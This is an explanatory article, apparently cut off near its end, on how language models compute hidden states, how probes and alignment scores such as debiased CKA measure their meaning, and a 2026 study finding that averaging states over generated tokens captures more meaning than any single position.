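# Where information is held in a language model's generated tokens

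## How a model generates text and what it computes at each position

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. For every piece it reads or writes, the network computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which carry information about the text that the visible words may not show. Researchers train small classifiers on hidden states to find out whether a model represents a statement as true, a request as harmful or its own answer as deceptive. Others use hidden states to search documents or compare models. All of them have to choose which hidden states to read, because a continuation of 128 pieces has 128 hidden states in every layer of the network.

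The state at the last position is a common choice for representing a text's meaning. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found that the average state over all positions of a continuation captures more of the meaning than the state at any single position. The sense in which meaning could be "spread over" the text depends on how these networks run.

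### From tokens to hidden states

Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Suppose a model continues the prompt "Where is Cork?" with "In the south of Ireland". If each word and the question mark count as one token, the prompt fills positions 1 to 4 and the continuation fills positions 5 to 9. Counting the continuation from its own start is often more convenient, and makes "In" generated position 1 and "Ireland" generated position 5.

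The network first replaces each token with a vector, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises the vector at every position. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called the hidden state at that position and layer. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) write the output of the top layer as an m × d matrix H, where m is the number of tokens so far and d is the number of components in each vector. For the four-token prompt, H has four rows.

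The model predicts the next token from only the bottom row, h_m. Each vocabulary token i has a learned vector w_i and a constant b_i, and its score is z_i = w_i · h_m + b_i. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, the hidden state is (1.0, 0.5) and one candidate has the vector (2, 1), which gives a score of 2.5. Against three other candidates with scores of 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, that candidate gets a probability of 64 percent. A greedy decoder always picks the most probable token. A sampling decoder picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations.

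The chosen token then goes back in at the bottom of the network as the next input, and the cycle repeats:

| Step | Token read (position) | Earlier positions available | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Where", "is", "Cork", "?" (1–4) | for each token, those before it | "In" |
| 2 | "In" (5) | 1–4 | "the" |
| 3 | "the" (6) | 1–5 | "south" |
| 4 | "south" (7) | 1–6 | "of" |
| 5 | "of" (8) | 1–7 | "Ireland" |
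| 6 | "Ireland" (9) | 1–8 | end of text |

The model selects each token using the hidden state at the previous position. It selects "In" using the state at the question mark, the last position of the prompt. It computes the state at "In" one step later, when it takes that token as input, and uses that state to select "the". A hidden state at a generated position therefore reflects both the token the model has just written and the choice it is about to make.

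### Attention and causal masking

Attention moves information between positions, while the rest of the layer processes each position separately. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state at each position. To update position t, it takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at each available position and converts the results into weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values, o_t = Σ α_tj v_j, where v_j is the value at position j and α_tj is its weight.

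Hydari and Iqbal work through this calculation for the three tokens "refund order please". At "please", the query's products with the three keys are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2, which become weights of about 31, 44 and 25 percent after rescaling. The two earlier tokens therefore receive about three quarters of the attention weight at the last position.

In a model that generates text, the sum runs only over positions j up to and including t. This is causal masking, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) defines as the restriction of each position to the current and previous ones. At "south", the model can use "Where is Cork? In the south" but not "of Ireland", though it may well have computed something about Ireland by then.

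Causal masking gives later positions more context than earlier ones. The model computes the state at "Where" from one token and the state at "Ireland" from nine, so an average over positions mixes vectors based on very different amounts of text. Wang, Isola and Cheung call this a known difficulty with averaging in causally masked models, and it makes their own result less obvious than it may sound.

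Masking also means that later tokens don't change the hidden states or outputs at earlier positions. In the notation of *ENTP* (2024), where D(x_1, …, x_n)_i is the network's output at position i, D(x_1, …, x_n)_i = D(x_1, …, x_i)_i. This holds because attention at each position covers only that position and earlier ones, and the rest of the network processes each position separately.

### The store of keys and values

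Earlier states never change, so the model doesn't need to compute them again. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), each new step requires only the newest token's query, but the keys and values of every token so far. Software therefore keeps the keys and values in memory, in the KV cache. When the model reads "of" at position 8, it computes new vectors for that position and fetches the seven stored key-value pairs in each attention unit of each layer. Keys and values are linear projections of hidden states, written k = W_K h and v = W_V h in *InfoFlow KV* (2026), where W_K and W_V are learned matrices, so the cache holds information about what the model computed at every position in each layer.

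Halfway through a sentence, the model's state is this whole store together with the newest hidden state. Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this claim in *Bottlenecked Transformers*. They show that past text can influence the continuation only through the stored keys and values and the final hidden state of the last token. They add that each store contains all the earlier stores, so it amounts to a step-by-step record of the model's predictions rather than one compressed summary.

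Older recurrent networks had to compress all the preceding text into one fixed-size vector. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) describes the transformer as a recurrent network with no limit on the size of its state. In this design, the last position has to hold only what the next token requires, not a summary of the text. The remaining information can stay at earlier positions, where later positions can look it up.

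*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a further restriction, which is that a layer at a new position can use only what lower layers produced at earlier positions. The top-layer state never enters the store. The model uses it to pick a token and then discards it, and only the token returns to the bottom of the network. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that token carries at most 16 bits. This restriction matters for the central study because Wang, Isola and Cheung average top-layer states, which no later step of the model uses. Researchers compute that average from outside the model. If the model has access to the same information, it is only through lower layers or the words already written.

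### Running finished text through the model again

Researchers often save the text a model generates and later run it through the model in one pass to get the hidden states, rather than recording them during generation. This is called re-embedding. The equation from *ENTP* justifies this because, given the same model, the same prompt and the same tokens in the same order, the state at each position is the same as it was during generation. The saved text has to be the exact token sequence, including the prompt. Without "Where is Cork?" in front, the state at "In" would be a different vector.

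In theory, continuing from the store gives exactly the same result as evaluating the full sequence again, which *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) calls "bit-level mathematical identity". In practice, computers round, so (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c), and a single pass over a whole text adds its numbers in a different order from a token-by-token run. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, traced diverging outputs in three open models to this cause. When they switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers, the two methods produced the same tokens in all 600 examples per model.

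Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, measured the error in a 14-billion-parameter model on 200 difficult science questions. Rebuilding the store of keys and values one token at a time reproduced the original bit for bit in all 12 cases tested. Rebuilding it in one pass gave keys and values that differed by about 1.2 percent in a 16-bit format and about 0.0004 percent in 32 bits. The next token was the same every time, but when the model continued from the 16-bit rebuild, 166 of the 200 continuations diverged from the original, after a median of 88 tokens. With the 16-bit rebuild, 49 final answers changed, while none did with the 32-bit rebuild.

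An error of one percent seems tolerable for averaging or classifying the states, but it is too large for determining what the model would have written next.

Lorup's last two experiments also support the claim that the store determines how the text continues. He swapped the complete set of keys and values between the two versions but left the tokens and the immediate next-token scores unchanged. In all 24 diverging cases, and in all 43 from a later version of the model, the continuation followed the version that the swapped-in store came from.

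### Probes and pooling

To find out what a hidden state h contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from h. The probe is usually linear, meaning it computes a score w · h + b and predicts that the property is present if the score is above a threshold. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) dates the rise of probing to 2016–2019, when researchers used it to catalogue the information in network activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length.

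A standard measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three true statements scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false statements scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The true statement scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, which is convenient for comparisons, but a high AUROC does not mean that any particular threshold works well in use.

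A successful probe shows that information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributed this limitation to the disconnect between the probe and the network it examines. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested directly whether a model uses what a probe decodes. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions wrongly, took a truth probe for it, and split its hidden state at the last prompt position into thousands of features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped between 13 and 27 percent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent, and removing random ones flipped 1 percent. When they chose the features on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the contrast weakened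 to 12 against 8.5 percent, though the order stayed the same.

A probe's accuracy at a position can also be a poor guide to whether the model uses the information there. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the positions showing the objects influenced the count, although a probe could barely read the count there. In the final layer, a probe read the count accurately from the same kind of position, but intervening there had little effect on the answer.

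A probe needs one vector per text, but a continuation of T tokens produces T vectors, h_1, h_2, …, h_T. Last-token reading uses only h_T, because the last position has had access to every earlier token and the next token is computed from that position's state alone. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) gives this justification for probing the end of a prompt. However, the last state may not retain information from every token it had access to.

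Mean pooling takes the average instead:

h_mean = (1/T) × (h_1 + h_2 + … + h_T)

In the Cork example, last-token reading uses the state at "Ireland", and mean pooling uses the average of all five generated states. Other rules take the largest value of each component across positions or weight the positions unequally. With a linear probe, averaging the states and then scoring the result gives the same answer as scoring each state and then averaging the scores, since the mean of w · h_t + b is w · h_mean + b. With any other kind of probe, the two answers can differ.

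### Four things "spread across positions" could mean

If the average outperforms any single position, at least four arrangements could explain the result, and they have different consequences for reading a model's state.

The same content could be repeated at every position with some noise added, so that h_t = c + e_t, where c is the shared content and e_t is the noise at position t. If the noise is independent across positions, averaging T positions divides its variance by T. Averaging helps here only by reducing noise, so a noise-free reading of any one position would work equally well.

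The information could also be divided between positions. The state at "south" might hold the part of the country and the state at "Ireland" the country, in which case removing noise from one state would never recover what the other holds. Averaging the states keeps some of both, each scaled down by the number of positions. The idea that the information is divided is close to the interpretation Wang, Isola and Cheung prefer when they write that tokens capture complementary information.

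The content may also be at a single position that varies from text to text. In "In the south of Ireland", the country appears at generated position 5, but another run might produce "Ireland, on the south coast" and put it at position 1. Even though one position would suffice in each text, a researcher who compares positions 1 and 5 across a thousand texts would find both mediocre and the average over positions better, because the average always includes the right position.

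Finally, the content could be available only from several positions combined. For example, one position might record whether a sentence contains a negation, and another whether the claim inside it is true. The truth of the whole sentence depends on both, and knowing only one may leave the odds at even. Averaging the two positions does not necessarily help. If the network codes each fact as +1 for yes and −1 for no along the same direction, false sentences average +1 or −1 and true ones average 0, so no linear probe can separate them. A more flexible probe could. The model could also work out the answer at a later position, since causal masking allows that position to draw on both facts, and the answer would then be held at a single position.

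## Measuring meaning by comparing patterns of similarity

To compare one position with an average over many, researchers need a score for how much meaning a vector holds. Wang and colleagues used a method that needs no labels. A probe alone would not be enough, because it tests one labelled property and nobody has labels for everything a caption means. Their method assumes that a good representation puts similar things close together, and it uses a separate model, the reference encoder, as the standard of similarity.

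Suppose every item in a dataset has two forms, such as a photograph and a caption describing it. The language model processes the captions, and the reference encoder processes the photographs. If items with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other, the language model's vectors must contain information about the content that the caption and photograph share, because the language model never received a photograph.

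### Two similarity matrices

Let u_i be the language model's vector for item i and v_i the reference encoder's vector for its counterpart. The two vectors come from different spaces, usually with different numbers of components, so comparing them directly makes no sense. Comparing items within each space does:

K_ij = u_i · u_j and L_ij = v_i · v_j

For n items, the similarity matrices K and L each have n rows and n columns, however many components the vectors have. An alignment score measures how closely the two matrices agree. Before computing the matrices, Wang and colleagues clip unusually large components and scale every vector to length 1, so each entry is the cosine of the angle between two vectors.

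For captions, the reference is DINOv2, an image encoder trained only on images. The dataset is 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, and the prompt asks the language model to imagine seeing what the caption describes. For proteins, the language model gets only the protein's name, and the encoder ESM-3 embeds its structure. Mathematics and science questions have no counterpart in another medium, so their reference vectors come from correct written solutions. The reference stays fixed, so any change in the score when the researchers read different positions comes from K.

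### Mutual nearest neighbours for four captions

The simplest alignment score is mutual k-nearest-neighbour alignment. For each item, it finds the k other items most similar to it according to K and the k most similar according to L, then computes the fraction that appear in both lists. The score is the average of these fractions over all items.

The table below gives invented similarities for four captions: "A spaniel on a beach", "A terrier asleep indoors", "A stone bridge over a river" and "A footbridge to a beach". The last two columns become useful later.

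| Pair | K (captions) | L (images) | K centred | L centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel, terrier | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spaniel, stone bridge | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Spaniel, footbridge | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Terrier, stone bridge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Terrier, footbridge | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.25 |
| Stone bridge, footbridge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

With k = 1, the image encoder matches each dog with the other dog and each bridge with the other bridge. In the language model, the spaniel and the footbridge are each other's nearest neighbours, because both captions mention a beach. The terrier's nearest neighbour is still the spaniel, and the stone bridge's is still the footbridge. Two of the four items have the same neighbour in both models, so the score is 0.5.

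Random matching would score 1/3, because each item has three possible neighbours. In general, the chance score for k neighbours among n items is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 when k = 10 and n = 1,024.

The score is sensitive to near-ties between similarities. Lowering the similarity between spaniel and footbridge from 0.6 to 0.35 would make all four neighbours match and raise the score to 1, even if the other five entries of K stayed the same.

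### Centered kernel alignment and its bias

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every entry of the two matrices. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for comparing networks that have more features (vector components) than there are data points. The paper showed that a measure that ignores all invertible linear changes to the vectors can't work in that situation. With so many features, a linear map can turn almost any set of vectors into any other, so the measure can't distinguish related networks from unrelated ones. CKA ignores only rotations and changes of overall scale.

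The original form subtracts from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then adds back the average of the whole matrix. If K_c and L_c are the results, then

CKA = Σ K_c,ij L_c,ij / √(Σ K_c,ij² × Σ L_c,ij²)

where each sum runs over all i and j. This works like a correlation between the two matrices, but it includes the diagonal, where each item meets itself. Those entries are large in both matrices whatever the items are. Unrelated vectors with many components are nearly perpendicular, so the other entries shrink towards zero, the diagonal dominates, and two matrices with nothing in common look alike.

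*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) approximates the size of this effect. For two unrelated random matrices with N samples and P features each, the approximation reduces to P/(P + N + 1). With 1,024 samples, that is about 0.01 for 10 features, 0.5 for 1,024 features and 0.83 for 5,000.

They also compared image networks with recordings of human brains. For magnetic recordings (MEG), biased CKA was high, but it was just as high after the recordings were shuffled so that they no longer matched the images. Debiased CKA showed no alignment with or without shuffling. For fMRI scans, it showed a small positive alignment, which disappeared with shuffling.

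Debiased CKA sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centring to compensate. If r_i is the sum of row i and S the sum of the whole matrix, each off-diagonal entry A_ij becomes

A_ij − r_i/(n − 2) − r_j/(n − 2) + S/((n − 1)(n − 2))

For the spaniel and terrier in K, the row sums are 1.3 and 0.9 and the total is 4.2, so the entry becomes 0.5 − 0.65 − 0.45 + 0.7 = 0.1. The last two columns of the table hold all the centred values. The products of each pair add up to 0.13, and the squares in the two columns add up to 0.04 and 0.49. The debiased CKA is therefore 0.13/√(0.04 × 0.49), or about 0.93. The language model scores much higher on this measure than on the neighbour score because its broad pattern is right and only the effect of the beach is wrong.

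Biased CKA for the same captions is also high, at 0.86, but it would average 0.69 if the items were paired at random. Debiased CKA would average exactly 0. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the formulas for these averages.

A debiased score from four captions is not trustworthy, even though chance scores average zero. By their formula, the typical size of a chance score is √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.71 for four items and 0.0014 for 1,024. With four items, one in six random pairings would score as well as the correct one.

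Wang and colleagues use debiased CKA as their main score. They use mutual nearest neighbours only as a check, because it depends on the choice of k and is noisy on small datasets.

### The convergence hypothesis

Comparing language models with image models in this way goes back to Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Two of them, Isola and Cheung, also wrote the central study with Wang. The hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if they learn from different data for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects, which correspond here to texts and images.

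They derive this convergence for an idealized world. Some models learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. At the optimum, the dot product of two items' vectors equals, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

which measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, these rates are the same in pictures and in text, so K and L match. Real captions leave a great deal out, and some sentences have no picture at all. Huh and colleagues' own example is "I believe in the freedom of speech".

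Their evidence came from comparing mutual nearest neighbours (k = 10) on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with image models. But the scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

Later papers differ widely on how strong the evidence for convergence is. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls it "already overwhelming", while several other studies from 2026 give reasons to doubt that.

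In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue that larger models get higher similarity scores even when they are no more alike. Greater width inflates biased CKA. Greater depth raises scores when researchers compare every pair of layers and report the maximum, since the maximum of more chance scores tends to be higher. To correct for this, they shuffle the pairing of captions and images many times, repeat the whole procedure each time, and find the threshold τ that about 5 percent of shuffled scores exceed. A raw score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ, so a raw 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Across 204 pairs of models, this correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge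 on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that image and language models agree even on neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 images, two models may pick the same neighbour for a car because the collection has nothing closer. In a collection of millions, the image model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When they enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million items, the score between text and images at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between text and images held steady only when k was set to 1 percent of the collection's size. The two kinds of model seem to agree on broad categories but to arrange the details differently.

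*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) rejects the view that agreement between models is limited to neighbouring items. The study connected all items into a minimum spanning tree, the network of links with the smallest total length, and found that larger models also agree more on these links. Agreement on actual distances was much weaker.

Shi and colleagues reply to all three. They found that about 88 percent of the tree links that two models share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree comparison mostly repeats the neighbour test. They attribute the collapse on large collections at least partly to keeping k fixed, which tests ever finer distinctions as the collection grows. They also attribute the lost CKA trend to correcting a maximum over layers. At a fixed layer, corrected CKA still rose with model size in all four families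 of language models, provided they clipped the features as Huh and colleagues had. Without clipping, the trend at middle depth in one family reversed from 0.70 to −1.00. Whether models converge on a common geometry is unsettled, because the conclusion can depend on whether the features are clipped.

The central study doesn't depend on convergence being true. It compares positions within the same model against the same reference, and it uses final layers rather than the best pair of layers. It also reports debiased CKA, and in Shi and colleagues' tests, the correction changed that measure's trends by at most 0.06. However, the study does use the same clipping step.

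Koepke and colleagues compared language models with DINOv2 on photographs of everyday categories and found that three directions of variation carried 80 percent of the weight in CKA. A higher CKA score against DINOv2 therefore probably reflects better agreement on broad categories. The improvement that Wang and colleagues describe when they call averaged states more "semantic" may be closer to telling dogs from bridges than spaniels from terriers.

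### Limits of the score

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an alignment score reflects average consistency with the reference across a dataset, rather than the correctness of any particular response. In a mutual nearest-neighbour score over 1,024 captions, one caption's neighbours contribute at most a thousandth of the total, so the model could get that caption's meaning completely wrong without visibly changing the score.

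Looking at one item's neighbours separately helps only a little. For example, one of the mathematics problems asks how many divisors 196 has. A model that gives the wrong number may still have a state close to its states for other divisor problems, which are the right neighbours according to the reference.

The score also depends on which encoder the model is compared with. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) told a text-only model to imagine either seeing or hearing a scene as it continued the caption. The instruction to see raised the model's alignment with DINOv2, an image encoder, and lowered its alignment with an encoder of natural sounds. The instruction to hear had the opposite effect.

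One caption was "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a fried-rice dish. Without an instruction, the model wrote about the dish's supposed origin in Thailand, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Thai dish, a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction to see, the model described rice, omelette and toppings, and the neighbours included filled pancakes and spaghetti. The second set matches the image encoder's similarities better. But geography is also part of the caption's meaning, and a reference built from maps might match the first set better.

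For the same reason, a low score can come from the reference encoder or the captions, so it doesn't show that a state holds little meaning. Gröger and colleagues found that small video encoders limited alignment however large the language model was, so the reference was probably the bottleneck there. Huh and colleagues got higher scores with more detailed captions, although Koepke and colleagues found that the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words.

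Unlike an alignment score, a supervised probe needs labels and tests only the labeled property, but it scores each text separately, so researchers can check each score against its label. It can also detect a property that barely affects overall similarity. Suppose every state has length 1 and one of its components is +0.1 for true statements and −0.1 for false ones. That component adds 0.01 to the similarity of two statements with the same truth value and subtracts 0.01 otherwise, so it has little effect on K. A probe reading the component would still separate true from false perfectly. A position with a low alignment score could therefore be an excellent place to probe for truth, and an average that improves alignment might not improve a probe for truth or deception.

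## Averaging and mixing generated tokens

In their main experiment, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Wang and colleagues measured how the alignment score changes with the positions they read. They used Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters. They put "Imagine what it would look like to see" in front of each of the 1,024 Wikipedia captions and let the model write 128 tokens. They then took the final-layer hidden state at every generated position and compared these states, singly and in averages, with DINOv2's vectors for the photographs. Because the model samples its tokens and each run gives different continuations, they repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

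One caption is "Poolbeg generating station after being closed down". Qwen3-14B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it did not reach the description within 128 tokens. Those tokens restate the request, identify Poolbeg as a power station in Dublin, suggest that it burned gas and conclude that it closed in 2017. The averaged states therefore come more from tokens about these facts and the task than from tokens about the station's appearance. Last-token reading would represent the station by the state at the 128th token, "Now", which begins a new paragraph. That state can draw on everything before it, but it is also used to predict how the paragraph continues.

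### One position against the average

Each position t from 1 to 128 has two scores, both computed over all the captions. One uses the state h_t alone, and the other uses the running average of h_1 to h_t. The single-state score goes up and down over the continuation, while the running-average score rises as more positions are included and ends higher than any single-state score.

They also compared four ways of getting one vector from the whole continuation:

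| Vector used for each caption | Debiased CKA | Mutual nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over all positions | 0.4106 | 0.1543 |
| Largest value of each component | 0.3505 | 0.1239 |
| Average weighted by attention | 0.2932 | 0.0981 |
| State at the best single position | 0.2910 | 0.0914 |

The mean scores 41 percent higher than the best single position on debiased CKA and 69 percent higher on the neighbour measure. With k = 10, a caption shares about 1.5 of its ten nearest neighbours with its photograph when the researchers use the mean, and 0.9 when they use the best position. Random vectors would share 0.1. Even with the mean, more than eight of the ten neighbours differ.

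Random variation in sampling the continuations can't explain the difference. Across the five seeds, the neighbour scores had a standard deviation of 0.0023 on average and 0.0057 at most, while the gap between the mean and the best position was 0.063.

The "best single position" is one index that all captions share. The researchers score each position across the whole dataset and keep the index with the highest score. If position 90 scored highest, they would represent every caption by the 90th state of its continuation, whether the 90th token was the name of a city or a comma. They can't pick the best position for each caption this way, because an alignment score is computed over a whole dataset. The comparison therefore shows that no fixed index does as well as the average, but it leaves open whether each caption has its own position that would.

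The arithmetic of the average makes this limitation easier to see. Before the vectors are all scaled to length 1, the similarity between the averaged states of captions i and j is

u_i · u_j = (1/T²) Σ_s Σ_t h_i,s · h_j,t

where h_i,s is the state at position s in the continuation of caption i. With T = 128, the sum has 16,384 terms, and only 128 of them compare states at the same index. A fixed position supplies just one term. Suppose the model mentions the sea at position 20 for one caption and at position 75 for another. The average includes the comparison between those two states, whereas no choice of a shared index does.

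In another respect, the comparison favours the single position, because the researchers choose its index by looking at the reference. They report the highest of 128 scores, which may be partly luck. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum of M scores between unrelated representations exceeds their common mean by at most Cσ√(log M), where σ is the spread of the scores and C is a constant. If C is √2, the usual value for bell-shaped scores, the limit for 128 positions is about 3.1σ. Chance scores on 1,024 items have a typical size of 0.0014, so the limit is about 0.004. Averaging the positions involves no such choice and still scores 0.12 higher than the best single position.

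The other two rows of the table help to interpret the gap. Taking the largest value of each component beats the best single state by a wide margin, even though it ignores how long a value lasts and treats large negative values as unimportant. Unlike a single state, it can combine components from different positions. The attention-weighted average barely beats the best single state. Attention often concentrates on a few tokens, and if it did so here, the weighted average would be close to a few individual states. At least by this standard, the weights the model uses to gather information for its next token are a poor guide to which states carry the caption's meaning.

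In a plain average, a state twice as long as another contributes twice as much to the sum. Wang and colleagues found that spikes in the alignment of individual positions tend to coincide with longer states, so the average already gives more weight to some of the better-aligned positions. They report that length alone does not explain the advantage of combining positions.

They also plotted one continuation along its main directions of variation. The individual states lie far apart, while the running averages stay in a compact region that goes with higher alignment. Part of that compactness is arithmetic. If m_t is the running average after t positions, then

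m_t = m_(t−1) + (h_t − m_(t−1))/t

so the hundredth state can move the average by only a hundredth of the distance between them. Running averages settle down whatever the states contain. The alignment scores, rather than the plot, are the evidence that they settle somewhere meaningful.

### Mixing three segments

A critic could accept all of this and still suppose that the later part of a continuation contains everything in the earlier part. Later positions can draw on earlier ones, after all, and the average might win merely because any single state is erratic. Wang and colleagues therefore compared averages with one another. They split the continuation into a first, a middle and a last third, each with about 43 tokens, and averaged the states within each third. If a, b and c are the three averages, a mixture is

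u = w_1 a + w_2 b + w_3 c

where the weights are not negative and add up to 1.

Each such set of weights corresponds to a point in a triangle. At a corner, one weight is 1 and the mixture uses only one third of the text. Along an edge, it combines two of the thirds, and inside the triangle it combines all three. The centre, where each weight is 1/3, gives almost exactly the ordinary mean. The researchers scored 210 combinations of weights, the number of points in a triangular grid with 20 points along each side.

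The best score was inside the triangle, with some weight on every third. If the last third had contained everything useful in the other two, giving them any weight would have diluted it, and the best score would have been at the last third's corner. The researchers conclude that tokens do not simply accumulate all the meaning as the text goes on, even though each state depends on what came before. This is stronger evidence than the pooling table because each corner is an average of about 43 states, which already removes much of the erratic behaviour of a single position.

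How demanding is the test? A simplified case with two segments gives an idea. Let r_1 be the alignment of the better segment with the reference, r_2 that of the worse segment, and ρ the alignment of the two segments with each other. Adding a little of the worse segment's similarity matrix to the better one's raises the score whenever

r_2 > ρ r_1

If the segments score 0.35 and 0.25, for example, the mixture helps as long as their agreement with each other is below about 0.71. The exact condition changes when vectors are mixed instead of matrices, because this adds comparisons between the first segment of one text and the second segment of another. A weaker segment can thus improve a stronger one; it only has to be reasonably good and make different errors. An optimum inside the triangle means that the three parts are not copies of one another, but the size of the improvement is a better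 guide to how much each part adds than the location of the optimum.

Choosing the highest score weakens the researchers' claim, because most of the 210 mixtures are inside the triangle and only three are at its corners, so chance favours a peak inside. By the same calculation as before, chance adds at most about 0.005 to the highest score for the 1,024 captions. The effect is probably smaller, because neighbouring mixtures use almost the same vectors, so they are not separate attempts. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of captions and photographs, the peak inside the triangle disappeared, which would not have happened if the search alone had produced it.

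They then cut the continuation into progressively shorter segments and repeated the test at each length. Combinations still scored higher than any of their segments alone, on both the neighbour measure and CKA. The first result therefore did not depend on where the boundaries between the thirds fell. This had been a reasonable concern because Qwen3-14B tends to restate the request before recalling facts about it, and a division into thirds could separate these two kinds of text by accident.

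### Mathematics, science questions and proteins

The same test gave the same pattern outside pictures. Wang and colleagues used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems in mathematics, and GPQA Diamond, 198 multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at graduate level. They also used proteins from UniProt, a public database. The standard of meaning is different in each case:

| Dataset | What the language model receives | Reference vectors |
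|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia captions | A caption and a request to imagine seeing it | DINOv2's vectors for the photographs |
| MATH-500 | A problem and a request for the correct answer | Vectors for correct written solutions |
| GPQA Diamond | A question with four options, and a request to choose one | Vectors for correct written solutions |
| UniProt | A protein's name and a request for a thorough summary | ESM-3's vectors for the protein's structure |

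In all three new settings, averaged states aligned better with the reference than the state at any single position, and a mixture inside the triangle aligned better than any one segment. Alignment still peaked inside the triangle when the researchers divided the mathematical and scientific answers more finely.

The mathematics and science results are weaker evidence about meaning than the caption result. With captions, the language model works from words and the image encoder from pixels, so shared vocabulary can't explain their agreement. A solution to a mathematics problem, however, is also text. If the model writes "prime factorization" for two problems, and the correct solutions to both contain that phrase, their vectors could be close for that reason alone. Averaging over many positions gathers vocabulary from the whole continuation, while a single position may not. Some of the improvement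 on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond could reflect shared wording rather than the logic of the solution.

The researchers' sample continuation for the problem of counting the divisors of 196 is 128 tokens long. In it, the model recalls the rule (factor the number into primes, add one to each exponent and multiply the results) and begins to illustrate it with letters. It has not yet written the factorization, 2² × 7², or the answer, 3 × 3 = 9. Good alignment at this point would therefore reflect the type of problem rather than its answer.

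GPQA Diamond also has fewer items than the other sets, so its scores are less stable. A chance score is typically about 0.007 in size with 198 questions, compared with 0.003 with 500 problems. Choosing the best of 210 mixtures could raise the GPQA Diamond score by as much as about 0.02 through luck alone. A peak inside the triangle only 0.01 above the best corner would therefore mean little on GPQA Diamond, though it would be some evidence on a set of 1,024 captions.

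For proteins, shared wording is not a concern because the reference vectors come from structures. The researchers give the language model a protein's name, such as human sigma alcohol dehydrogenase, and ask for its gene, family, weight, structural domains, function, binding sites and interactions. The model has to rely on what it learned from text. In the sample continuation, it writes that alcohol dehydrogenases come in several classes and that the best-known ones are in the liver, then starts to list their genes.

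However, alignment does not require the model to have information about the molecule's shape. Proteins in the same family tend to have similar structures, so a model that identifies the right family will place the protein near the right neighbours. A name that contains "alcohol dehydrogenase" largely indicates the family. The protein result extends the finding to a very different kind of reference, but the agreement could again reflect broad categories, as it probably does for the photographs.

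### Other models, image encoders and lengths

Wang and colleagues repeated the caption experiment with three other language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B-Think and gpt-oss-20B). In each, the average over generated positions aligned better with the images than any single position did, and the best mixture of segments was inside the triangle. All four models are fairly small and can write out long reasoning before they answer, so their agreement is weak evidence about models that reply in a few words.

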